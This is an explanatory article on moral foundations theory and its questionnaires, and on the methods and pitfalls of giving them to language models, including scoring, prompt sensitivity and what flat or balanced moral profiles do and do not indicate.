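# Moral foundation profiles of language models and what flat or balanced profiles indicate

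## Moral foundations theory and its questionnaires

Moral foundations theory, from social psychology, holds that people's moral judgments come from a few basic concerns, called moral foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Psychologists use short questionnaires to measure how much weight a person gives each foundation, and the scores make up that person's profile. Researchers now give the same questionnaires to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, and treat the scores as the model's moral profile.

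Some models score about the same on every moral foundation. Such a model may weigh all five concerns evenly, like a person who minds disloyalty as much as cruelty, or it may give nearly the same number to every question regardless of content. A profile is flat if its scores are nearly equal, whatever the cause, and balanced if someone also interprets those scores as a real, even weight on every foundation. That interpretation requires evidence, and the first thing to examine is the questionnaires, which psychologists wrote for people.

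### The five foundations

Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed the theory in 2004. Until then, moral psychology had dealt almost entirely with justice, rights and welfare. Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009) argue in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations* that this focus left out much of what conservatives, and people in many non-Western cultures, regard as moral. Haidt and Joseph searched lists of virtues from many cultures and eras for widespread concerns for which evolutionary theorists had already described a plausible psychological mechanism. They settled on what became the five foundations.

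The *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2008) includes items for each of five foundations. Care is concern for those who suffer or are vulnerable, and for one item respondents rate how much it matters "whether or not someone suffered emotionally". Fairness covers rights, justice and reciprocity ("whether or not someone was denied his or her rights"). Loyalty means standing by one's family, group or country ("whether or not someone showed a lack of loyalty"). Authority covers obedience, duty and tradition, and a typical statement is "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn". Purity combines disgust at contamination with ideas of chastity and the sacred ("Chastity is an important and valuable virtue"). Older papers call care "harm" and loyalty "ingroup".

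Graham and colleagues call care and fairness the individualizing foundations, because they protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and purity the binding foundations, because they tie people into groups, roles and duties. In the United States, this division closely tracks the political left and right, and most of the early research was about that link. The division does not match left and right everywhere, since socialist movements have often put the group above the individual and libertarians on the right prize individual liberty.

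### The MFQ-30 and how to score it

The standard questionnaire is the MFQ-30, which dates from July 2008. It has 30 scored items, six for each foundation, in two parts. Graham and colleagues published a full validation in 2011.

In the first part, respondents rate how relevant various considerations are when they decide whether something is right or wrong, from 0 ("not at all relevant") to 5 ("extremely relevant"). In the second part, they rate their agreement with statements, from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Each part has three items per foundation. A six-point scale has no midpoint, so a respondent who wants to stay neutral must choose 2 or 3.

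Graham and colleagues describe relevance ratings, in which people report what matters to them, as "self-theories about moral judgment". They added the statements to get closer to people's actual judgments.

Two further items are attention checks and do not count toward any score. Item 6 asks how relevant it is whether someone was good at math, and item 22 states that it is better to do good than to do bad. An attentive person rates the first low and agrees with the second. An earlier version of the questionnaire used belief in astrology for the same purpose. In a sample of 1,613 adults, Graham and colleagues excluded 65 who had rated astrology in the upper half of the relevance scale. Those 65 had higher averages on all five foundations than everyone else, and their ratings varied less, so careless answers from people can look like strong, uniform moral concern.

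Scoring is addition. The table works through one invented respondent, with the answers in the order of the item numbers.

| Foundation | Items | Answers | Total (0–30) | Average (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 1, 7, 12, 17, 23, 28 | 4, 4, 5, 4, 5, 2 | 24 | 4.00 |
| Fairness | 2, 8, 13, 18, 24, 29 | 4, 4, 5, 4, 3, 2 | 22 | 3.67 |
| Loyalty | 3, 9, 14, 19, 25, 30 | 1, 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 | 14 | 2.33 |
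| Authority | 4, 10, 15, 20, 26, 31 | 2, 1, 3, 4, 1, 2 | 13 | 2.17 |
| Purity | 5, 11, 16, 21, 27, 32 | 2, 3, 0, 2, 1, 1 | 9 | 1.50 |

Suppose this person also gave 0 to the math item and 5 to the item about doing good, passing both checks. The scoring sheet of the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* lists the average totals of politically moderate Americans as 20.2, 20.5, 16.0, 16.5 and 12.6, in the same order. This person scores above these averages on care and fairness and below them on the other three foundations, which is the usual liberal pattern.

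A profile has a level as well as a shape. The level is the average of all the foundation scores, here 2.73 on the 0–5 scale and 2.86 for the American moderates. Someone who circles 3 for every item without reading any of them would get a total of 18 on each of the five foundations and a level of 3.0, which is close to the ordinary human figure. The scores alone don't show that this person ignored the questions.

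The attention items might catch a respondent who answers 3 to every question, depending on the cutoff. Such a respondent would pass a rule that drops only people who rate math at 4 or 5 or who disagree that doing good is better. Andersen and Dichas (2026) use a tighter rule in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*. They require a math rating in the lower half of the scale and a rating for doing good in the upper half, so no one can pass by repeating a single number. After the 35 least attentive people were removed from a Norwegian sample, 92.2% of those remaining met this standard, but only 33% gave the most extreme correct answer to both items.

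Another weakness of the MFQ-30 is in its wording: a higher rating on any of the 30 scored items raises the score for that item's foundation. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements whatever their content, therefore raises the scores for every foundation at once. The statements in the 2009 paper, by contrast, included two that the researchers scored in reverse, one of them about turning in a brother who had committed murder.

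### How people score

The best-known finding is that in the United States, liberals rate care and fairness well above the other three foundations, while conservatives weigh all five more equally. Graham and colleagues showed these averages only in a graph, but *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* (Graham, Nosek and Haidt, 2012) gives the numbers for the same respondents, 1,174 liberals and 500 conservatives who volunteered through a research website. The questionnaire was a slightly earlier version of the MFQ-30, with scores from 0 to 5, and about two thirds of the respondents answered any given part.

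| Foundation | Liberals, relevance | Liberals, agreement | Conservatives, relevance | Conservatives, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 4.00 | 3.53 | 3.43 | 2.98 |
| Fairness | 3.78 | 3.76 | 3.11 | 3.05 |
| Loyalty | 2.60 | 1.85 | 2.72 | 2.32 |
| Authority | 2.44 | 2.39 | 2.88 | 3.58 |
| Purity | 2.33 | 1.63 | 3.02 | 3.04 |
| Highest minus lowest | 1.67 | 2.13 | 0.71 | 1.26 |

Conservatives endorsed the five foundations more equally than liberals did, but still unevenly. On the agreement items, their individualizing average (3.02) and binding average (2.98) are practically the same, yet they scored 1.26 points higher on authority than on loyalty. Comparing only the two averages hides these differences among the five foundations. The most conservative respondents do not have flatter profiles either, with agreement scores ranging from 2.52 for loyalty to 3.93 for authority. This unevenness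 matters because some researchers have interpreted a flat profile in a language model as a conservative one.

The sample was not representative, and Graham and colleagues note that it had too many people who called themselves only slightly conservative. But the political pattern held among American, British and other respondents in the first study of the 2009 paper. In another study in that paper, 8,193 volunteers said how much money they would want for acts such as kicking a dog or renouncing their citizenship. Conservatives again spread their concern more evenly across the foundations than liberals did. Libertarians were more willing than liberals or conservatives to take money to violate each of the five foundations, so their profile differed more in level than in shape.

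A Norwegian web-panel sample of 1,282 people, collected in September 2021, provides scores for a whole population instead of political camps. Highly educated adults are slightly overrepresented in it. Andersen and Dichas report its scores with each answer coded from 1 to 6, so totals run from 6 to 36. Subtracting 6 puts them on the American 0–30 scale.

| Foundation | Norwegian mean (6–36) | Standard deviation | Reliability (alpha) | Norwegian mean (0–30) | US moderates (0–30) |
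|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 26.7 | 4.2 | .62 | 20.7 | 20.2 |
| Fairness | 27.0 | 3.8 | .64 | 21.0 | 20.5 |
| Loyalty | 21.6 | 4.6 | .71 | 15.6 | 16.0 |
| Authority | 22.0 | 4.5 | .68 | 16.0 | 16.5 |
| Purity | 20.0 | 5.0 | .72 | 14.0 | 12.6 |

The last two columns are surprisingly close. Four of the five foundations agree to within about half a point, and purity differs by 1.4 points. Some of this agreement may be luck, because different samples answered in different languages. Still, neither country's typical profile is flat, since care and fairness score higher than every binding foundation, by at least 4.7 points in Norway and at least 3.7 among the American moderates.

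### What is wrong with the questionnaire

Critics have two main complaints about the MFQ-30 as a measure of people, and both affect how much a flat profile can tell anyone.

The first criticism of the questionnaires is their modest reliability. Researchers usually measure this with Cronbach's alpha, which ordinarily runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the items of a scale correlate more strongly. They commonly look for about .70. In the 2009 paper, the three relevance items for authority reached only .39, and the four agreement items for loyalty only .24. The finished questionnaire does better. *The Effect of Moral Congruence of Calls to Action*, a protocol for a study of charitable giving, quotes values from .65 for fairness to .84 for purity. But a Dutch study, *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, found alphas below .53 on every foundation with a 20-item short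 form. Alphas are low partly because the items for a foundation cover a broad range of topics. The care items, for example, cover compassion, cruelty to animals and whether killing can ever be right, and the same person can reasonably agree with some and not others.

Based on the Norwegian figures, the typical error in one person's score on a foundation is roughly the standard deviation times the square root of one minus alpha, or 2.3 to 2.6 points depending on the foundation. The error in the difference between two scores is larger, around 3.5 points. A person whose care total is three points above their loyalty total may therefore weigh the two equally, and a person with identical totals may weigh them differently. These errors affect individual profiles but have little effect on averages over a thousand people.

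The second complaint is about structure. If there are five foundations, the items should form five clusters, with each item correlating mainly with others for the same foundation. Factor analysis tests this. Graham and colleagues found that five correlated factors fitted their data better than one, two or three, but that comparison doesn't show that the five-factor model fits well. Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, ran five studies with 11,496 people in total and found that none of the earlier models fitted adequately. In the model that did fit, care and fairness each remained a single factor, while the binding foundations split into five: loyalty to clan, loyalty to country, hierarchy, purity and sanctity. Their model also needed a general factor across all the items, which they label "general/acquiescence". So some of what raises or lowers a person's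 whole profile may have little to do with any particular moral concern.

Results also vary by place. *Moral Intuitions and Political Orientations among Norwegian Voters* (2024) supports the five-factor model in Norway. *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* describes the evidence as inconclusive, with the model failing most often outside Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. If the factor structure differs between two populations, the same score may not mean the same thing in both.

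Even in the Norwegian data, the five scores appear to carry less information than five independent scores would. According to Andersen and Dichas, care and fairness correlate at .61, and the three binding foundations correlate with one another at .64 to .67. Correlations between the two groups are much weaker, from .08 to .37. Unreliable scales make correlations look smaller than they are, and the standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two alphas. This raises the correlation between care and fairness to about .97, and between loyalty and authority to about .96. The correction is rough and probably overshoots a little, but taken at face value, it means that a Norwegian's profile is close to two numbers, one for individualizing and one for binding concerns, with some added detail.

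### The MFQ-2 and the vignettes

*Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) replaced the MFQ-30 with the MFQ-2, which has 36 items on a five-point scale, six for each of six foundations. It has six foundations because it splits fairness into equality, the concern that people receive equal treatment and equal shares, and proportionality, the concern that people receive what their effort or merit deserves.

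The supplement to their paper shows why the split was needed. The team gave 840 people in the United States and India the old questionnaire and a large pool of candidate items. Among the Americans, every equality item correlated with the old fairness score, at .23 to .47, but most items about merit did not. The statement that harder-working people should end up with more money correlated at .00, and the one that skilled people deserve to earn more at −.12. The old fairness score had been measuring equality and help for people in need, and had largely missed fairness as reward for merit, which many people value.

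The same data show that the old questionnaire worked less consistently across countries. One candidate item says that it is not the respondent's problem if someone else has suffered. Agreement with this item should go with lower scores on the old care scale, and it did in the United States, where the correlation was −.35, but in India the correlation was only −.05. Acquiescence would produce that result, since people who tend to agree with every statement will agree with both the care items and their opposite, but the supplement does not establish the cause.

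For the next round, Atari and colleagues cut the pool to 90 items and tested them on 971 people in India, the United States and Iran. They looked for items whose answers did not bunch at the top or bottom of the scale, removed redundant ones, and ran factor analyses on 73 of those that remained. Depending on the settings, the statistics supported five to seven factors, and the researchers chose six. The whole project surveyed 25 populations in their local languages.

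Two of the changes affect how to interpret flat profiles. The five-point scale has an exact middle, so a respondent can now choose the midpoint for every item. A profile that is flat at a high level is also more surprising now, because it requires agreeing both that the world would be better if everyone earned the same and that people who work harder should earn more. A thoughtful person could hold some version of both views, but someone who strongly endorses both may be agreeing with everything.

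The Moral Foundations Vignettes instead describe specific acts. Each vignette is a single sentence about an act that violates one foundation, and respondents rate how wrong the act is on a five-point scale from "not at all wrong" to "extremely wrong". *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women*, a study that used a Polish translation, gives three examples: a boy jumps a queue because his friend works there (fairness), an employee undermines all of her boss's ideas in front of others (authority), and a morgue worker eats pizza off a corpse (purity). The set also covers a further foundation, liberty, and separates emotional from physical harm. Because respondents judge particular acts, the vignettes depend less on people's theories about their own morality, but more on local detail. In the original loyalty vignette, the American ambassador jokes in Britain about how stupid Americans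 are, and the researchers had to change this to the Polish ambassador in Germany.

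## How a questionnaire is put to a language model

A person fills in the MFQ-30 once, from top to bottom, and circles a number for each item. A language model takes in a text, called the prompt, and continues it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To get a rating, a researcher has to write the prompt, decide how much of the questionnaire to include, and turn the continuation into a number. Researchers have not yet agreed on a standard way of doing this, as Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) point out in *Survey Response Generation*. These choices can change the same model's profile.

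### One item, from prompt to score

For item 14 of the MFQ-30, respondents rate how relevant it is "whether or not someone showed a lack of loyalty". Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) gave all 30 items to 15 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4, in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*. Their prompt mentions decisions about right and wrong, followed by the question "how relevant is the following consideration to your thinking", the item, and the six ratings with their meanings. It ends with an instruction to begin the response with an integer from 0 to 5 and then give the reasoning.

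A program reads the integer from each reply. The researchers ask the question ten times, each time in a new conversation, and average the ratings. If item 14 averages 2.4, the loyalty score is the mean of that 2.4 and the averages for the other five loyalty items. Most runs put a persona prompt before the question, but the researchers also collected a profile for each model without one.

Researchers word the task in different ways. Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, told GPT-3 and PaLM to "label how relevant the sentence is in determining what is right and wrong". Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, gave the MFQ-2 to four models in eight languages and asked how well each statement describes "you or your opinions". A model could do the labelling task by estimating what people in general find relevant, whereas Aksoy's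 prompt asks about the respondent.

That difference can matter, at least for moral dilemmas. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, gave models scenarios in which a self-driving car must kill one of two groups, and asked which outcome was better "for autonomous driving". When they asked which was better "for you" instead, 11% to 36% of the answers changed, depending on the model.

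Abdulhai and colleagues also showed the answer format with an example, the sentence "The sky is blue", and rotated its label through all six ratings so that none would have an advantage. They asked each item 50 times at temperature 0. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At 0 the model always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should give nearly the same answer every time.

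Yet for the first ten items, the ratings from one version of GPT-3 had standard deviations of 0.45 to 1.17. If these figures come from the ordinary prompt, as they seem to, the example's label was the main thing that differed between repeats. In that case, changing the label on a sentence about the sky was enough to move some moral ratings by about a point. Rotating the label balances this out on average, but five of the six examples attach some moral relevance to the color of the sky, which may teach the model that a label need not fit its sentence.

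### One item at a time or the whole list

*QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025) presents a software framework for giving questionnaires to language models and compares three ways of presenting the items. A researcher can ask each item in a new conversation, ask the items one after another in the same conversation, or put the whole list in one prompt. In the test, ten models each played 7,530 real participants in an American election survey and rated each participant's feelings toward 16 social groups from 0 to 100. With three runs for each method, this came to 10.8 million answers.

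For the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, the whole-list prompt brought the spread of answers within demographic groups about 8% closer to the human data than separate conversations did. It hardly affected how well the model predicted individuals, and it took about an hour and a half of computing instead of nearly three and a half. But the best method varied among the smaller models, and one of them did best with separate conversations.

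When the prompt included the earlier questions and answers, Llama 3.3 70B's answers to the question about gay and lesbian people moved toward the middle of the scale. This made them match the human answers better, since many respondents had also answered neutrally. On a moral questionnaire, the same shift would flatten the profile by shrinking the differences between foundations, and there would be no human answer to check it against.

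The order of the items can also affect the results. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies that gave models the Political Compass Test, a quiz of 62 political propositions. In one of these studies, the team shuffled the propositions into 100 random orders and got substantially different results from run to run. Costa and colleagues ask one item per conversation to avoid such effects.

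If each item is asked in a separate conversation, though, the researcher can still average the six loyalty ratings but loses the usual evidence that they belong together. Cronbach's alpha and factor analysis both need correlations across respondents, and asking one model ten times does not provide ten respondents. The model's third answer to item 14 is no more related to its third answer to item 3 than to its seventh answer to item 3, so the expected correlation between any two items is zero, and so is the expected alpha. This would hold even if all six items measured loyalty perfectly.

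Asking the items in a single conversation restores the correlations between answers, but they are hard to interpret because a model that has just written 4 may write 4 again to match. A researcher can also vary something that affects every item, such as the persona the model plays. Costa and colleagues used 100 personas, which gives a table of 100 rows and 30 columns, much like the data from a human survey. Alphas computed from it would describe the characters a model plays and might not apply to its answers without a persona.

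### Three ways to get a rating

A model can get different ratings for the same item even when the prompt is fixed. Before writing anything, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose the probabilities for item 14 are as follows (the numbers are invented).

| First token | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
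| After normalizing | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | – |

First-token scoring uses these probabilities directly. It multiplies each digit by its probability, adds up the results, and divides by the total probability of the six digits:

rating = (0 × q₀ + 1 × q₁ + 2 × q₂ + 3 × q₃ + 4 × q₄ + 5 × q₅) ÷ (q₀ + q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + q₄ + q₅)

q₀ is the probability that the first token is 0, and likewise for the other allowed digits. The division normalizes these probabilities so that they sum to 1, ignoring all other tokens. In the example, the probabilities of the allowed digits sum to 0.80, so the rating is 2.32 ÷ 0.80, or 2.9.

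The other two methods, majority vote and the mean, use sampled answers. Suppose ten valid replies contain 2 four times, 4 three times, 5 twice and 3 once. Majority vote takes the most common answer, which is 2, while the mean is 3.3. The same set of probabilities has produced ratings of 2, 2.9 and 3.3. The gap between 2.9 and 3.3 is due to chance, since a mean of ten draws from this distribution is typically off by about 0.4, and more repeats would close it. Majority vote would stay at 2 with any number of repeats.

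Temperature also changes the result. At temperature T, the formula first raises each probability to the power 1/T, so a lower temperature makes the most likely token even more likely. At 0.1, the setting Costa and colleagues used, the digit 2 in the example gets about 95% of the probability and the rating falls from 2.9 to 2.1. At temperature 0, all three methods give 2.

Abdulhai and colleagues chose majority vote because a mean can be a rating that no human respondent could give. This is true of single items, but people's foundation scores are averages too. Majority vote also discards information, since two items with means of 2.6 and 3.4 can both have 3 as their most common answer. Using means has a drawback too, because a model that assigns equal probability to all six digits on every item gets a mean of 2.5 throughout and a perfectly flat profile.

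First-token scoring needs only one query per item, but some companies reveal only part of the probabilities. OpenAI's interface returned only the 20 most probable tokens. Costa and colleagues gave any digit missing from that list the lowest probability on it. Their two main measures, of how much ratings vary between repeats and between personas, barely changed when missing digits were given a probability of zero instead. For the smallest models, these measures also agreed well with results from 50 sampled answers per question at three temperatures.

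However, normalizing can hide a refusal. If a model is 98% likely to start with a word such as "I" to begin a refusal, the formula still calculates an ordinary-looking rating from the remaining 2%. A low total probability for the six digits would reveal this, so researchers who use the method should report that total.

Ahnert and colleagues advise against first-token scoring. They had ten open-weight models answer American and German political surveys as if they were real participants, and collected 32 million answers by eight methods. They checked whether each method gave the same answers when they reversed the options or replaced them with letters. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, first-token scoring reached only 0.27 for the largest models. A method that restricts the model's output to the valid options reached 0.74.

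Their case is weaker for moral questionnaires, because three of their four datasets were about whom people voted for. On the fourth, which used a five-point scale, first-token scoring matched human groups' answers slightly better than the restricted method did.

Researchers can also combine methods. For the Political Compass Test, *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) describes averaging first-token probabilities over both orders of the answer options and then taking the most probable answer.

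The right number of repeats depends on how much the answers vary. Aksoy ran the MFQ-2 100 times per language for each model. In French, Llama 3.1 scored exactly 5.00 on care every time, and a single run would have given the same score. Repeats measure only the uncertainty that comes from chance, so a hundred identical answers to one prompt don't show how the model would answer a slightly different one.

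### Prompts that force an answer

Many models don't pick a rating unless the prompt requires one. Röttger and colleagues found that 10 of 12 earlier studies using the Political Compass Test had tried to force a choice. They gave ten models the propositions and the four answer options without an instruction to pick one. The models gave valid answers to at most 76% of the propositions, and four models, three of them versions of GPT, gave none.

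They then read 100 of the invalid replies. Of these, 95 emphasized that the model could not hold an opinion, and 63 gave arguments for both sides. Only 6 were outright refusals, so most of the replies a scoring program would throw away did discuss the proposition.

Forcing a model to choose an option works better on some models than on others. When Röttger and colleagues added to the prompt that the user would lose their job if the model did not choose, GPT-3.5 mostly complied, the Llama 2 models stopped giving valid answers, and GPT-4 gave almost none under any version of the prompt. These models are old, but researchers still write such prompts. The template in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) allows only the exact wording of one option and warns that any other word makes the response invalid. Oh and Demberg told models never to start a response with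 "I", which blocks the usual opening of a refusal.

Aksoy's instructions for the MFQ-2 go further and forbid apologies, notes and disclaimers, along with the words "cannot", "unable", "instead", "as", "however", "it", "unfortunately" and "important". They also forbid negative sentences about the subject of the prompt. The lowest option on the scale, "Does not describe me at all", is itself a negative sentence, so a model that applied this rule literally would avoid the lowest rating, and all its scores would rise. Not every model avoided it. Llama 3.1 averaged 1.33 on equality in Arabic, which is possible only if most of its ratings were 1.

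A forced rating may still be informative, since it shows which way a model leans when the prompt requires an answer. But a 3 looks the same whether the model would have given it anyway or gave it only because the prompt ruled out any response except a rating.

Dropping the refusals can also distort the score if the model doesn't decline items at random. Suppose a model rates three authority items at 4 and declines the other three. Dropping the refusals gives an authority score of 4.0, while counting each as the midpoint, 2.5, gives 3.25. If a stricter prompt gets ratings of 1, 1 and 2 for the declined items, the score is 2.67. The same model's score therefore varies by more than a point depending on how the researcher handles refusals. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), a test of how well models predict people's survey answers, warns that invalid responses may not be random.

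Invalid replies can make up a large share of the total. When Oh and Demberg repeated an earlier experiment with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, about 20% of 50,000 replies named neither case. They excluded these replies, as the original study had. In later runs, a typical invalid reply was that the model could not choose because people would die either way. Oh and Demberg regard that as a good response in principle, though it adds nothing to the calculated preferences.

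Costa and colleagues lost much less data. They repeated failed questions and then accepted ratings that came later in the reply. But if even one item still had no rating, they dropped the whole persona for that model, so the set of personas differs somewhat between models.

### How far wording, order and format move the answers

If two versions of a questionnaire differ only in wording or layout, a respondent should get about the same score on both. Psychologists call this parallel-forms reliability, and *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) treats sensitivity to trivial prompt changes as a failure of it. For methods that use probabilities, *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) adds that the whole distribution over the options, not just the top answer, should stay stable.

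Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, measured how stable answers are in four model families (Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen). They used three sets of factual questions and three sets about values or opinions, and changed the prompts in seven ways that should not affect the answers. They set the temperature to 0, so chance played almost no part. They measured consistency as the share of prompt versions that produced a question's most common answer.

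| Change to the prompt | Factual questions | Value and opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Format (spacing, separators, layout) | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Labels (letters, numbers, symbols) | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrase of the instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |

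Value and opinion questions were less stable than factual ones under every change, but the gap was tiny for synonyms and large for order and format. The figures for option order need some caution because they are so low. A model that can answer a factual question should choose the same answer wherever it is listed, yet consistency on factual questions was below one half. Kamal and colleagues explain how they tracked the correct answer through the shuffling, but it is less clear how they matched the options on questions with no correct answer.

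Other measurements found milder effects of option order, though these vary a lot by model. Kreutner and colleagues summarize their earlier experiment with nine models, in which reversing the options left 69% of answers fully stable for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 50% for Llama 3.3 70B and only 8% for Llama 3.1 8B. All nine models favored whichever option came last. Most also chose the middle option significantly more often when the scale had one, which matters for the MFQ-2 because its five-point scale has a middle option.

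*AuAu* (2026), a test for authoritarian attitudes in models, suggests the opposite. Reversing the options shifted the average rating by only 0.03, and the models' average scores in the two orders correlated at 0.93. The results are compatible because *AuAu* compares averages, which can stay the same while individual answers change in both directions. But a moral profile consists of five or six scores, each based on six items, and such scores are less stable than an average over a whole test.

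Paraphrasing a question can change a model's answers more than the table suggests. Röttger and colleagues tried ten wordings of the question that introduces each proposition, such as asking for the model's "view" or its "thoughts". GPT-3.5 switched between agreeing and disagreeing with 23 of the 62 propositions, depending on the wording. Its overall position moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test, but stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under every wording.

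Oh and Demberg have the most detailed figures for moral judgments. Changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed 53% of the answers from Llama 2 7B, 38% from Mistral 7B, 36% from Llama 3 8B and 20% from Llama 3.1 70B. They sampled at temperature 0.6, so some answers would have changed anyway, but chance can't explain all the changes. With the new labels, Llama 2 almost always chose (B) or gave an invalid reply, whatever the two cases were.

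The largest of these models was also the steadiest, but better models can still have the problem. *When Synthetic Users Fail* tested survey predictions on two closed commercial models and found that answers still flipped when the researchers reversed the options or rewrote a list of personal details as a sentence.

A preference for one answer position can look like a moral preference. Case 1 spared the larger group in about three-quarters of the scenarios that Oh and Demberg reused from the earlier study, so a model that always answered "Case 1" would seem to favor saving more lives. After Oh and Demberg balanced the scenarios, several apparent preferences shrank or vanished.

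The MFQ-30 has a similar weakness, because a higher rating always means more moral concern. A model that favors the last option gets higher scores on every foundation if the scale runs from 0 to 5, and lower scores if it runs from 5 to 0. The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and average the scores. This removes the shift in level, but a model that always picks the last option gets 5 in one order and 0 in the other, which averages to 2.5 on all five foundations. Only the separate results for each order would show that this flat profile came from the position of the answers.

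## What counts as a flat profile and how to measure it

A model that always picks the last option can get exactly equal scores on all the moral foundations. Few profiles are exactly flat, so researchers need a measure of flatness and a standard to judge the result against.

### Level, spread and shape

The psychologist Raymond Cattell proposed in 1949 to split the information in a profile into level, scatter and shape. Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser developed the idea in a 1953 paper that became the classic treatment. *Some New Measures of Profile Dissimilarity* (Budescu, 1980) defines level as the mean of a respondent's scores, scatter (or spread) as how widely they are dispersed, and shape as their rank order.

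For k foundation scores x₁ to xₖ, where k is 5 for the MFQ-30 and 6 for the MFQ-2:

level L = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₖ) ÷ k

range = highest score − lowest score

standard deviation = √{[(x₁ − L)² + (x₂ − L)² + … + (xₖ − L)²] ÷ k}

A perfectly flat profile has a range and standard deviation of 0 across foundations, whether its scores are high or low. The average scores of politically moderate Americans have a range of 1.32 and a standard deviation of 0.49 on the 0–5 scale.

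Subtracting a respondent's level, meaning their average score, from each of their scores removes differences in level between respondents. Scores of 3.5, 3.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 2.0 average 2.8, so they become 0.7, 0.7, −0.3, −0.3 and −0.8. Someone who scores one point higher on every foundation gets the same five numbers. But every flat profile becomes five zeros, whether the respondent rated everything 1 or everything 5, so the level is worth reporting too.

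The subtraction also can't undo the effect of the ends of the scale. A strong enough habit of giving high ratings flattens a profile as well as raising it, because scores can't go above 5. If someone's care items would average 4.5 and their purity items 2.5, but the habit adds 1.5 to both, care stops at 5 while purity rises to 4, and the gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.

When the spread is small, a profile's shape means little because the order of the foundations depends on tiny differences. Five foundations can be ranked in 120 different orders, and Budescu's scheme assigns a perfectly flat profile to all of them. This is a problem when researchers compare a model with people by correlating their profiles, because correlation ignores both level and spread. A model's profile with scores all between 2.98 and 3.02 can correlate perfectly with a strongly liberal profile.

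Distance measures account for level and spread, but they can make a flat profile look human. On the 0–30 scale, someone who circles 3 for every item is 6.8 points from the average American moderate (the square root of the summed squared differences). The invented liberal respondent from the earlier example, who read every question, is also 6.8 points away. Andersen and Dichas warn against treating closeness to human averages as evidence of human-like answers, because the models that failed their attention check scored close to the Norwegian averages.

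### Four things called flat

Researchers can mean several different things when they describe a model's answers as flat, stable or balanced.

| What stays the same | What to compare | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation scores | The five or six scores in one profile | Range or standard deviation across foundations |
| Answers to different items | All 30 or 36 ratings | Standard deviation across items |
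| Answers in different languages or personas | Ratings of the same item under each condition | Standard deviation across conditions, averaged over items |
| Answers on different runs | Ratings of the same item with the same prompt | Standard deviation across repeats, averaged over items |

A profile is flat when all its foundation scores are equal. A model that gives every item the same answer has a flat profile, but so does a model whose answers vary widely if they average to the same score for each foundation. Flatness is different from stability across languages, personas or repeated runs. A model that always rates every care item 5 and every purity item 1 has a stable but very uneven profile.

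Costa and colleagues measured variation across personas and variation across repeats separately. Their "moral susceptibility" is the standard deviation of an item's mean rating across personas, averaged over the 30 items. Their "moral robustness" is 1 divided by the average standard deviation across repeats. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest robustness of the 15 models, about 108, which means its standard deviation across repeats averaged less than 0.01. But changing the persona moved its ratings about as much as it moved a typical model's. Across all 15 models, the correlation between the two measures was −0.03. Robustness also depends on the temperature setting, and it grows without limit as the temperature approaches 0.

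"Balanced" is just as ambiguous. Aksoy describes GPT-4o-mini as relatively balanced because its scores differed little between one group of languages (English, French, Spanish and Russian) and another (Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Farsi). The table, calculated from Aksoy's group averages, compares the difference between language groups with the range of scores across the six foundations.

| Model | Average gap between language groups | Range across foundations, English group | Range across foundations, Chinese group |
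|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.24 | 2.05 | 1.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.48 | 2.05 | 1.34 |
| MistralNeMo | 0.44 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.45 | 1.62 | 1.41 |

GPT-4o-mini has the smallest gaps between languages, but in the English group it averages 4.64 on care and 2.59 on equality. MistralNeMo has the flattest profile in both groups, although Aksoy names it and Llama 3.1 as models that favor the English group.

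"Balanced" also has political uses, which don't imply equal weight on every foundation. Aksoy discusses earlier work in which models imitated the moral foundations of liberals and conservatives, and asks whether models can keep "neutral or balanced stances". Here, a balanced model is one whose stances don't shift with the political identity in the prompt. Andersen and Dichas wrote a persona prompt about a Norwegian with a "moderate, balanced" view who gives somewhat more weight to care and fairness, so the persona is politically moderate but doesn't have a flat profile. They left this prompt out of their main comparison.

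### Four respondents with one profile

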